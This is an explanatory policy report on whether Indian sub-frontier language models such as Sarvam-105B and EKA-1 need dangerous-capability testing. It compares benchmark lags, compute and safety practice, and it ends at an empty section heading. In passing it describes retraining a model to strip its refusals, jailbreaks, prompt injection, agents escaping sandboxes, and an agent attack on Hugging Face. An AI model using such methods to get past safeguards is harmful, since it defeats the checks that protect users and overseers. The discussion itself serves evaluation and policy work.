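# Do Indian foundation models behind the frontier need dangerous-capability testing?

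## What is dangerous-capability testing, and which Indian models are at issue?

Sarvam-105B is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code in response to written requests. The Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI trained it in India on processors subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme. Anyone has been able to download it since 6 March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026). Sarvam AI's announcement, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, gives scores for mathematics, coding, general knowledge, web search and Indian languages. None of these benchmarks measures how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and the model card Sarvam AI published with the weights includes no such measurement.

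OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given date, routinely test for dangerous capabilities before a release. Sarvam-105B is a sub-frontier model, meaning that it is general-purpose but clearly weaker than the frontier models of its date. It is at least arguable that such a model does not need testing before release, because it gives an attacker nothing that a stronger model does not already offer and the money would do more good elsewhere.

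### What the test measures

Dangerous-capability testing measures whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, in this case biological weapons and cyberattacks, regardless of what its developer has trained it to refuse. A safeguard test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. People often confuse the two because both involve asking a model alarming questions, but a model can look safe on one test and unsafe on the other.

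Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer decides its models must never help anyone play chess. One model learned from its training text to play at master strength, and the developer then trained it to refuse every question about the game. It gets a perfect score on a safeguard test. A capability tester, however, would first get around the refusals, perhaps by retraining the model a little, and would then find that it plays very well. A second model has had no refusal training and will suggest a move in any position, often an illegal one. It fails the safeguard test completely, but nobody could win a game with its advice. If chess were dangerous, the first model would be the one to worry about, at least once someone outside the company could retrain it.

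A high score on a dangerous-capability test is bad news, but a low score is reassuring only if the tester made a real effort to bring the ability out. A model that refuses to answer or misunderstands the question's format looks much like a model that does not know the answer.

Tests of bias and factual accuracy are even further from dangerous-capability testing. Indian researchers have built many of them, which Animesh Jain and Kunal Thakur list in a white paper for the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government. Indic-Bias tests how fairly a model treats 85 Indian identity groups. MILU covers 42 subjects in 11 Indian languages and draws on regional and state examinations, so it includes local history, festivals and laws as well as science. A ministry choosing a model has good reason to look at both, but neither tests whether the model could help someone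 break into a power company's network.

Testers of dangerous capabilities have four main methods. With question sets, they ask the model many specialist questions and count the right answers. With agent tasks, they give the model tools and a sealed-off computer system, and check whether it can complete a job such as finding a flaw they planted. In expert red-teaming, biologists or security specialists question the model at length and judge how much its answers would help someone with bad intentions. In human uplift trials, testers split volunteers into groups, give the model to only one group, and compare how well the groups do on a safe version of the task. Each method takes roughly more work than the one before it. A small team can run a question set in a day or so, while an uplift trial needs volunteers, supervision and often months.

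Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other tools available. If 20 out of 100 volunteers finish a task with search engines and textbooks, and 30 out of 100 finish it when they also have an Indian model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If the comparison group also had a stronger foreign chatbot and 35 of them finished, the Indian model would add nothing. The existing tools used for comparison are the baseline, and a release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what those tools already create. Much of the disagreement about sub-frontier models is about which baseline is fair.

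### Weights, experts and compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. Anyone who downloads them can use the model without an account with the developer, and can train it further on material they choose. Running the smaller models takes less hardware than one might expect. Sarvam AI describes running Sarvam-30B, the smaller of its two March releases, on a MacBook Pro.

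Model weights normally come with a licence that sets out what users may lawfully do. Sarvam's two models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), from the state-funded university consortium BharatGen, is listed under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use. The difference matters much less to someone who already intends to commit a serious crime than to a lawful user such as a bank.

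Parameter counts need some care because many of the Indian models are mixtures of experts. In such a model, layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. In Sarvam-105B, the router picks eight of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token. The model therefore has 10.3 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any given token, out of 105 billion in total.

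Active parameters also drive the cost of training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model, and a common rule of thumb puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

By this rule, Sarvam-105B took about as much compute per token to train as a conventional model a tenth of its size. Several laws use training compute as a crude proxy for capability, which a regulator can calculate before anyone tests the model.

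### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) leads the programme, which funds everything from datasets to computing. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, puts its budget at ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (about ₹104 billion, or a little over a billion US dollars).

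The largest need is for GPUs, the specialised processors used to train models. Jain and Thakur report that ₹4,563.36 crore of the budget is for computing capacity. Ten months into the mission, the Press Information Bureau announced a common pool of 18,693 GPUs. It put the price at under ₹100 an hour after a 40% subsidy, compared with $2.50 to $3 an hour for global models. By December 2025 the pool had passed 38,000 GPUs and the price had fallen to ₹65 an hour.

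In January 2025 the mission also invited proposals for Indian foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, and by April it had received 506. It chose four teams in the first round, including Sarvam AI and Soket AI, and eight more that September, including BharatGen and the IT-services company Tech Mahindra. Sarvam's award was a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Outlook Business in *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. BharatGen's share was later put at ₹989 crore by Agarwal (2025) in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*. Its executives told Shinde (2025), for *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*, that most of this would also go on GPUs.

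Here, a sovereign model is one that a team trains in India with public support so that the country need not depend on foreign systems. Such models start out behind, but Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, gave Anzar and Shivam of Business Standard reasons for building them. He said India should keep its access to the technology even when it disagrees with other governments over policy, know what went into a model before using it in sensitive sectors, and be able to repair the model when something goes wrong. Bal also wants models that fit Indian languages and habits. For example, a global model might recommend Tylenol for a headache, where an Indian would think of Crocin. Jain and Thakur add that any bias in a foreign model passes into every application that relies on it.

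None of these reasons requires a model to be the best in the world. A government that wants security of supply will keep backing domestic models even if they trail for years, so the question of what to do about models behind the frontier is unlikely to go away by itself.

These reasons also don't settle whether the weights should be public. The Indian Express noted that some observers doubt whether a model can be sovereign when anyone in the world may modify and redistribute it. But there was also pressure within India for openness. Outlook Business reported that Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked why Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised work remained closed while privately funded start-ups gave theirs away. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the mission's support was an exchange of compute for equity, and the company later promised permissive licences.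 That exchange also matters for testing, because a state that supplies processors in return for a stake can attach conditions to its support more easily than it could impose them on a purely private laboratory.

### The models

Many of the models were launched around the India AI Impact Summit, which the government hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Forbes India covered the launches there of Sarvam's pair, Param2, and a Hindi-first model from Tech Mahindra meant to help students with difficult subjects, starting with physics. ANI reported in *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) that Sarvam announced two more models in July as part of a platform on which organisations can build their own systems. Gnani unveiled Evon v3.3 in August, as The Indian Express reported in *Gnani unveils sovereign AI stack ‘Artha’ featuring open-weight model, enterprise agents* (2026).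 Gnani is mainly a voice company, but Evon is a general text model.

The November releases were Soket's EKA-1 and ZenteiQ's small Dhīr models, followed by Chariot-1. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) covers EKA-1 and the Dhīr models. CIOL's *IndiaAI Mission-Backed Chariot Launches Indigenous Foundation Models for Indian Languages* gives Chariot-1's specifications, and Gupta's *India's AI Push* (2026) gives its launch date.

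In the table, "not given" marks a detail missing from the launch coverage.

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Total parameters (active) | Licence | Public weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | Sarvam AI | March | 105 billion (10.3 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Sarvam AI |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | March | 30 billion (2.4 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Sarvam AI |
| Param2 | BharatGen | February | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | CC BY-NC 4.0, non-commercial | Yes | BharatGen |
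| Hindi education model | Tech Mahindra | February | 8 billion | Not given | Not given | Forbes India |
| Sarvam 7B and 70B | Sarvam AI | July (announced) | 7 and 70 billion | Not given | Not given; private preview from August | ANI |
| Evon v3.3 | Gnani | August | 30 billion (about 3.5 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, on request | The Indian Express |
| EKA-1 | Soket | November | Not given | Not given | Not given; described as "open" | IANS |
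| Dhīr 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | November | 2 and 5 billion | Not given | Not given | IANS |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | 25 November | 10.7 billion (4 billion); also 1.7 billion and 745 million | Not given | Not given | CIOL |

The gaps for EKA-1 matter most because, of the models listed, it comes closest to one of the two dangers. Jain and Thakur list Soket as developing an open-source model of 120 billion parameters, but that figure described a plan and may not apply to the model Soket released. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, told IANS that the company had tailored EKA-1 to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. The purpose is presumably defensive, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can also find them for attackers.

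Sarvam-105B is the largest of the models whose size is known. Shinde reports that BharatGen plans a trillion-parameter model, and Kanchwala reports the same of Sarvam in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

The table omits some general-purpose models, though the question of whether to test for dangerous capabilities applies to them too in principle. Sarvam-M, an open-weights model of 24 billion parameters from 2025, is adapted from Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI Launches 24B Parameter Open-Source LLM for Indian Languages*. It presumably owes much of its capability to the French model. *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (Madgula, 2026) also describes Krutrim, from the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, and the Hanooman family, but does not give the sizes or licences needed for a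 comparison. Zoho and CoRover have models for business use with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

Dangerous-capability testing mostly does not apply to speech-only and document models. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a speech synthesiser does the reverse, and a document model extracts what is already on the page. None of them supplies expertise that would make a novice more dangerous. They can do other kinds of harm, but a test for biological or cyber capability would not detect it. For example, Gnani's Vachana can clone a person's voice from less than ten seconds of audio, according to Forbes India, which would be useful to fraudsters.

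The exemption applies only while a model is just a converter. Chariot is working towards a single speech model that can also reason, according to CIOL's *Chariot Builds 11B AI Model Under IndiaAI Mission, Focuses on Speech*, and such a system should count as a general-purpose model. Specialised science models are harder to classify. Vaidya 2.0, from the analytics company Fractal, answers difficult medical questions and, according to Forbes India, did better than GPT-5 on a demanding health benchmark. Medical knowledge is very different from weapons knowledge, but the two overlap enough in biology that a narrow label is a poor reason to exempt such a model from testing.

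## How far behind the frontier are the Indian models?

By Sarvam AI's own figures, Sarvam-105B was about a year behind the frontier at answering science questions and at least 16 months behind at repairing software when it came out in March 2026. The gap looks wider on the few independent scores. Sarvam-105B is the best model to measure because it is the largest Indian model of known size, and the others are probably further behind.

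The lag here is the time between Sarvam-105B's release and the release of the first leading model that did as well on the same test. It does not predict how long Sarvam would need to catch up, since leading models keep improving.

### Sarvam's own scores

Sarvam AI published results on more than a dozen tests, four of which are the most useful here. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix known bugs in real software. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects, and BrowseComp tests whether a model can find facts that take a lot of web searching.

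All the scores in the table are percentages that Sarvam AI reported, including those for other companies' models.

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | Humanity's Last Exam | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | March 2026 | 78.7 | 45.0 | 11.2 | 49.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 80.1 | 50.6 | Not given | Not given |
| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 75.0 | 57.6 | Not given | 21.3 |
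| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 75.4 | 66.6 | 9.6 | 14.7 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 81.4 | 68.1 | 14.3 | 28.3 |

Sarvam chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as peers for its model. Both are open-weights models of about the same total size as Sarvam's. Sarvam presents Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini as larger models of the previous generation, although their developers haven't published the sizes of these two models.

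On science questions, Sarvam-105B is close to all four. It scores slightly below o4-mini, which came out 11 months earlier. LLM Stats' *o3-mini vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* (2026), from a site that collects published scores, puts it ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out 13 months earlier. The lag therefore seems to be about 11 to 13 months.

On software, however, every other model in the table does better, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini by more than 20 points. According to LLM Stats, o3-mini was ahead here too. Anthropic reported 49% for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so the lag is at least 16 months. Developers run this test with different supporting software, so the estimate could be off by a few months.

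The lag on Humanity's Last Exam is at least 11 months, judging by o4-mini. Sarvam-105B's best result is in web search. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 54.9 on the web-search test BrowseComp in a comparison by the Chinese company Moonshot AI that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, which suggests a lag of seven months or more. Sarvam's advantage over the older models may come partly from its training, which included practice at web search and tool use.

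The frontier had moved well beyond the models in the table by the time Sarvam-105B came out. In the same comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights model from November 2025, scored 71.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 60.2 on BrowseComp. It also scored 44.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it used tools, so that score is probably not directly comparable with Sarvam's 11.2. Sarvam AI says in its model card that Sarvam-105B stays "within a narrow margin of frontier models", which is defensible for some of the tests it chose but not for software.

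### How far to trust these figures

Developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond may be fairly reliable, even though developers have an interest in the results. The research organisation Epoch AI compared reported scores with scores from its own runs, and they were within three points of each other for Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and several others. The comparison did not include Sarvam, but an error of three points would not change the estimated lag much.

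Sarvam's published scores are also inconsistent in places. Sarvam AI's announcement lists Sarvam-30B's score on AIME 25, a set of competition mathematics problems, as 80.0 in the table and 88.3 in the text. The second figure is the score of the larger model, Sarvam-105B, and was probably copied by mistake. A discrepancy in the scores for Qwen3-Next, another model Sarvam chose as a peer, matters more because it changes Sarvam-105B's ranking. The announcement gives Qwen3-Next 34.46 on SWE-bench Verified, which puts Sarvam-105B third of four in its peer group, but the Sarvam AI model card gives Qwen3-Next 60.9, which puts Sarvam-105B last.

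In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, by amounts that may differ between models, so the estimated software lag needs support from another test.

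The older knowledge and mathematics tests, by contrast, have become too easy. Sarvam-105B scores 98.6 on Math500 and its three peers score between 97.0 and 98.2, so the results are almost no evidence of which model is stronger.

### Independent scores

The company Artificial Analysis tests models itself and averages the results into an index. In April 2026, its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reported index scores of 18 for the larger model and 12 for the smaller. GLM-4.5-Air scored 23 and gpt-oss-120b scored 33, so the index does not show the rough parity that appears in Sarvam's own table. A Qwen model from July 2025 with only 30 billion total parameters scored 22.

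The best model was much further ahead. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 of the index, which averages ten benchmarks and replaced some saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, led with a score of 51. Artificial Analysis seems to have used the same version for Sarvam-105B. If so, Sarvam-105B scored about a third as much as a frontier model three months older.

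A score of 18 is hard to convert into a lag in months. Qwen3 32B, from April 2025, scored 17 and was far from the best model of its day, so the lag on this broader measure is more than 11 months, and possibly much more.

Artificial Analysis also reports results from a second software test, Terminal-Bench Hard, in which models must complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer. Sarvam-105B succeeded 1.5% of the time, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam-30B succeeded 2.3% of the time, but both Sarvam scores are so low that the difference between them means little. The gap with GLM-4.5-Air supports the view that Sarvam-105B is further behind on software than on science, without relying on SWE-bench Verified, which has faults.

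It did better on some other multi-step tasks. It scored 25 on the part of the index that covers such work, compared with 21 for GLM-4.5-Air, and was also ahead on a test of tasks from real occupations. So the model seems to be weak at command-line work in particular, rather than at acting on its own in general.

Param2 seems to have no independent score of this kind. It has 2.4 billion active parameters, the same as Sarvam-30B, so it is unlikely to be much closer to the frontier than Sarvam-105B.

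### The November update

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for the larger model as Sarvam-105B-1711, with the size unchanged. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026) reports that the company's average over eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 for the original model to 73.9 for the new one, and that its measure of Indian-language ability rose from 30.1 to 79.1.

These gains are large, but the competition is modest. Sarvam's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI लॉंच केलं नवं मॉडेल* (2026), places the model in the "Flash-Lite category", named after Google's cheap, fast models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 on the same eight tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3. On this evidence, Sarvam has roughly caught up with current budget models at following instructions and using tools in conversation, but it could still be far behind the best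 models at science or software.

Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, notes that nobody has independently verified the results, and the new model card describes them as internal tests. They also do not replace the March figures. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the customer documentation, says the company's service now runs on the new weights but still quotes the March scores for mathematics and web search. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam*, an overview from late November, gives a price for the model but no score on the current version of the index, 5.0.1. That version uses a different set of tests, so the April score of 18 would not carry over.

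The lag estimates above therefore apply to the March weights. The current weights could lag by less or more, depending on whether the extra training improved science and software as much as conversation.

### Training compute

Another way to place a model is by how much computation went into it, which does not depend on anyone's choice of tests. Sarvam AI says that it trained the 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B model on 16 trillion. The rule of thumb then gives:

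Sarvam-105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Sarvam-30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Published estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By these estimates, GPT-4 took about 27 times as much compute to train as Sarvam-105B, and Grok 4 took nearly 700 times as much.

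Sarvam-105B has a higher reported score than GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even though its compute alone would place it before GPT-4 and more than three years behind the frontier. Sarvam reports 90.6%, while OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4. Some of the difference may come from test questions leaking into newer training data, but most of it probably reflects better data and training methods, which let developers get more out of the same compute than they could in 2022. Compute is more useful for comparing models of the same date than for comparing a new model with an old one.

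The formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Sarvam used reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding, science, web search and tools, but did not say how much compute it took. If it took as much as the first stage, the total for Sarvam-105B would double to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still about a thirteenth of GPT-4's. The formula also omits the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to run experiments that Sarvam discarded. The November weights had further training, which would add to the total. Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory* says this training ran on Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

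The government subsidized Sarvam's use of 4,096 H100 processors for six months, which suggests an upper limit on the compute used to train the March models. Each processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 30% of that speed the whole allocation comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4. Sarvam presumably used much of this for other models and experiments, if it used the full allocation. But the limit is 26 times the estimate from the formula, so an accurate figure would require Sarvam's records.

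By similar rough arithmetic, Param2 would have needed more than 50 trillion training tokens to match the compute of Sarvam-105B, Evon v3.3 about 35 trillion and Chariot-1 about 31 trillion. Those would be very large amounts for such small models, so all three probably took less compute than Sarvam-105B. This assumes their developers trained them from scratch. If a developer starts from someone else's model, as Sarvam did with Sarvam-M, the compute used to train the original counts too.

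The planned Sarvam 70B could be an exception. If it uses all its parameters for every token and Sarvam trains it on 12 trillion tokens, training would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times as much as the 105B model.

### Why general scores are only a rough guide to danger

General benchmarks give some information about dangerous capabilities. Abilities tend to rise together as models improve, and a model that loses track partway through a long technical problem is unlikely to guide someone through one. But a model that is a year behind the frontier in general ability is not necessarily a year behind in biology or cyberattacks.

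One reason is that the tests measure different skills from those used in laboratory work or cyberattacks. In GPQA Diamond, a model chooses among written answers, and only some of the questions are about biology. Practical laboratory work depends much more on noticing what has gone wrong and knowing what to try next. In SWE-bench Verified, the model is given a description of a bug and has to repair it, whereas an attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has described.

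Average scores can also hide large differences between a model's abilities. Sarvam-105B looks like a capable agent on BrowseComp but hardly able to use a computer on Terminal-Bench Hard. Developers can widen such differences by choosing what to train on. A company that leaves specialist biology out of the training text may get a strong general model that can provide little information about pathogens. Training for cybersecurity, as Soket did with EKA-1, may make a model better at it than its general scores suggest.

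Sarvam-105B usually guesses when it does not know an answer, so it scored −60 on an Artificial Analysis test that penalises wrong answers. A novice who cannot tell which answers are wrong would get less help from such a model than its score on an ordinary exam implies. The errors would matter less to an expert, who can recognise them.

Finally, a model's score depends on which version was tested and whether it could use tools. Tools alone raised Sarvam-105B's score on AIME 25 from 88.3 to 96.7. If the company's internal figures are right, further training then added 31 points to its average on conversational tasks without making the model larger. The 1.5% score on Terminal-Bench Hard is probably the best public evidence that the March weights would be little use for an unaided cyberattack, but it does not apply to the weights that Sarvam released in November.

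## What do Indian developers and government bodies test now?

No Indian developer or government body appears to have published a dangerous-capability test of an Indian model. Sarvam AI has trained its models to refuse harmful requests, and the government funds work on deepfakes, bias and the security of AI systems. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, works with models that can find flaws in software, but its aim is to find weaknesses in Indian systems, not to decide whether the models are safe to release.

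### Sarvam AI's safety training

The March announcement covers safety in one paragraph. Sarvam AI worked from a taxonomy of risks and an internal model specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. It modelled the specification on the "constitutions" that some frontier developers publish. The company then built a set of prompts covering standard risks and risks specific to India. The announcement gives no examples of the Indian risks, but they might include incitement against a caste or religious group, which a foreign dataset could easily miss.

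Sarvam added harder prompts through automated red-teaming, in which software generates many hostile requests and tries them on the model. The company trained the model to imitate safe answers paired with these prompts.

All of this is safety training, and an outsider can't tell from it how well the training worked. Sarvam has published no figures for how often the finished model refuses harmful requests or mistakenly refuses harmless ones.

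Sarvam probably has refusal rates for its models, or had them at some point. Automated red-teaming needs something to judge the model's answers to find which prompts get past it, and counting those judgments gives a refusal rate. Sarvam also has commercial reasons to measure refusals, since the smaller model runs its platform for conversational agents and the larger one runs its assistant, Indus. So the lack of a published refusal score is only weak evidence that nobody at the company measured refusals.

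The lack of a published dangerous-capability test is stronger evidence. The training process Sarvam describes would not produce such a result as a by-product, so someone would have had to run the test deliberately. Sarvam may have done this privately, and there are good reasons not to publish details of the pathogen information a model can provide. But frontier developers usually publish at least a summary, and a reassuring result would have fitted well among the many favourable scores in Sarvam's announcement. It seems more likely than not that Sarvam did not run a test, though the company has not said so.

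Another reason to test the finished model is that the safety examples came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning came afterwards. In that later stage, Sarvam rewarded the model for correct results and for qualities such as following instructions and formatting answers well. Sarvam does not list a reward for refusing harmful requests, though "overall quality" may have included one.

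Sarvam also left out KL regularisation, a common penalty in this kind of training for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning began. According to Sarvam, the penalty conflicts with maximising the reward. Leaving it out may well be a good choice for mathematics, but it also removes one of the things that would have helped preserve the model's earlier refusals. The refusals may have survived anyway. The simplest way to find out is to test the weights that people download, and to repeat the test on the November weights.

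A refusal test might take Sarvam little extra work, judging by its benchmark for Indian languages. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages; 50 were general chat and the rest were science, mathematics and coding. It presented each translation in both its native script and the Latin letters that people often use in messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of language and script, usefulness and verbosity.

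Those four qualities do not include safety. But Sarvam could reuse much of the same setup to measure a refusal rate for every language, by replacing the 110 prompts with harmful requests and having the judge record whether the model complied. Someone would need to check the translations and a sample of the judgements. A dangerous-capability test would be harder to build this way, because the judge would have to assess whether technical answers were correct, and it could mark a fluent wrong answer as right.

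### The other developers

Soket's EKA-1 may be the more interesting model to test for cyber capability, because Soket tailored it partly to cybersecurity. It has 26 billion parameters and Soket trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. If it uses all its parameters for every token, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, roughly 60% more than the first stage of Sarvam-105B's training. The figure would be lower if EKA-1 is a mixture of experts.

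EKA-1 can also handle multi-step tasks, execute code, and run in an air-gapped environment, on computers with no connection to outside networks. An air gap makes it harder for a model to do damage elsewhere by accident. But Soket also cannot watch for misuse there, as a company can when it runs the model on its own servers, so more depends on what Soket learned about the model before handing it over. Financial Express mentions no safety test of EKA-1 or of ZenteiQ's Dhīr models, which came out at the same time.

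The launch of Chariot-1 a few days later followed much the same pattern. The IT ministry's statement, as reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), gives precise efficiency figures. Chariot's encoding of Indian scripts needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's, and training its three model sizes together is 62% faster than training them separately. The report includes no comparable figure for safety. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, launched the models himself, so the government was willing to endorse them publicly without announcing a safety figure.

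In November 2026, BharatGen formed an advisory board of eight people from finance, technology, policy, academia and the armed forces, according to Free Press Journal's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. The board will advise on governance, technology and adoption, but it has no stated power to approve or block a decision. None of its members is described as a biologist or a specialist in testing AI models. The board could still be useful, for example if a former deputy chief of the army asked how the models could be misused, but it does not replace testing by outsiders.

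In the table, "not mentioned" means only that the press report in the last column contains no information about testing. The developer may have published test results elsewhere, or tested the model without publishing the results.

| Developer | Safety training | Refusal test | Bias test | Dangerous-capability test | Outside safety tester | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Described | No score published with the March models | No score published with the March models | None published with the March models | None named | Sarvam AI |
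| Soket | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Financial Express |
| ZenteiQ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Financial Express |
| Chariot | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | IANS |
| BharatGen | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; has an advisory board | Free Press Journal |

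Krutrim and Tech Mahindra are not in the table, but their absence is not evidence about their safety work either way. For the four developers below Sarvam, the table supports only the conclusion that the companies and the ministry did not include safety results when they presented the models to the public. Journalists also leave things out, and a launch report is a much weaker guide than a model card. The evidence on Sarvam is stronger because it comes from the company's own documents. Its model card for Sarvam-105B covers the architecture, benchmark scores and running instructions but has no section on safety.

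### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

A government institute could in principle do the testing that the developers have not done. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, together with the common pool of GPUs and the call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. Sarvam-105B was available to download within 14 months of the announcement, but the institute had still not been formally constituted after 20.

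The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. According to *India Takes the Lead* (2025), from IndiaAI, the IT ministry division that runs the mission, universities, research bodies and companies will join a central hub and take on projects under the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar. This has some advantages for a country that is starting late, since the hub can draw on existing expertise instead of hiring all of it. The design suits dangerous-capability testing less well. A lab that specialises in bias can publish most of what it finds, but a team testing biological capability must keep its questions and results secure, and someone must be responsible for telling the developer and the government about worrying results.

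The government advertised for a director for the institute in May 2026, and applications closed on 2 June. The duties listed in IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) include finalising the institute's scope of work, so its remit was still undecided 16 months after the announcement. The director will also oversee model evaluation, red-teaming and risk assessment for AI systems "developed and deployed in India". This wording is broad enough to allow a dangerous-capability test of Sarvam-105B. But the advertisement also emphasises India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic circumstances, which suggests a focus on bias and language more than on weapons.

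A second advertisement, in September, sought a general manager for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The manager would lead the evaluation of models for "safety, robustness, and risk" and, according to IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), support the "establishment and build-out" of the institute, including its design and technical capabilities. The institute presumably did not yet have a testing team, since it still needed someone to help build it.

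On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, indicated that the institute had not yet been formally constituted. Ayush (2026) reports in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that Shrivastava wants to add to the pillar's 13 projects once it is. He also cited Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails. So the people running the mission are aware of dangerous capabilities, at least in foreign models.

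Other parts of the government have moved faster on AI. In April 2026 the IT ministry set up a group to coordinate policy between ministries and a committee to give technical and policy advice, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). Both follow recommendations in the governance guidelines India released in November 2025. Either body might one day ask for a model to be tested, but neither needs a laboratory to coordinate policy or give advice.

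Rudra Chaudhuri, of the policy initiative Global Innovation Square, argued in Hindustan Times that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing models, foreign or Indian, for release to Indian users. He wants an institute for this work, with a standing like that of India's atomic energy and space agencies. His reasons are mostly about fitness for use. Officials and executives want to know whether a model works in Indian languages, and officers want to know whether an Indian-built model is suitable for the armed forces. These are good reasons for an institute, but one built to answer these questions could do its job well without ever testing for biological or cyber capability.

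The delay also limits what India can do abroad. India was not among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 and which has since run joint tests of models. One of these, led by Singapore and published in 2025, examined safeguards on subjects such as crime and privacy in ten languages, including Telugu, spoken mainly in southern India. Chaudhuri's broader point applies here too. India has a seat in most of the forums where governments discuss AI standards, but it would carry more weight if it brought its own measurements.

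Another recruitment notice describes work close to dangerous-capability testing. In August 2026 the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which helps ministries put their services online, advertised for one researcher to attack the government's own AI systems before they go into use. The duties in *AI Safety Researcher* (2026) include trying jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its refusals, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read. The researcher would also check for bias, made-up answers and agents that escape from a sealed-off environment.

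That is a demanding job for one person. Skill at getting past a model's refusals would also help with dangerous-capability testing, but NeGD does not include measuring biological or cyber capability among the duties.

### The 13 Safe and Trusted AI projects

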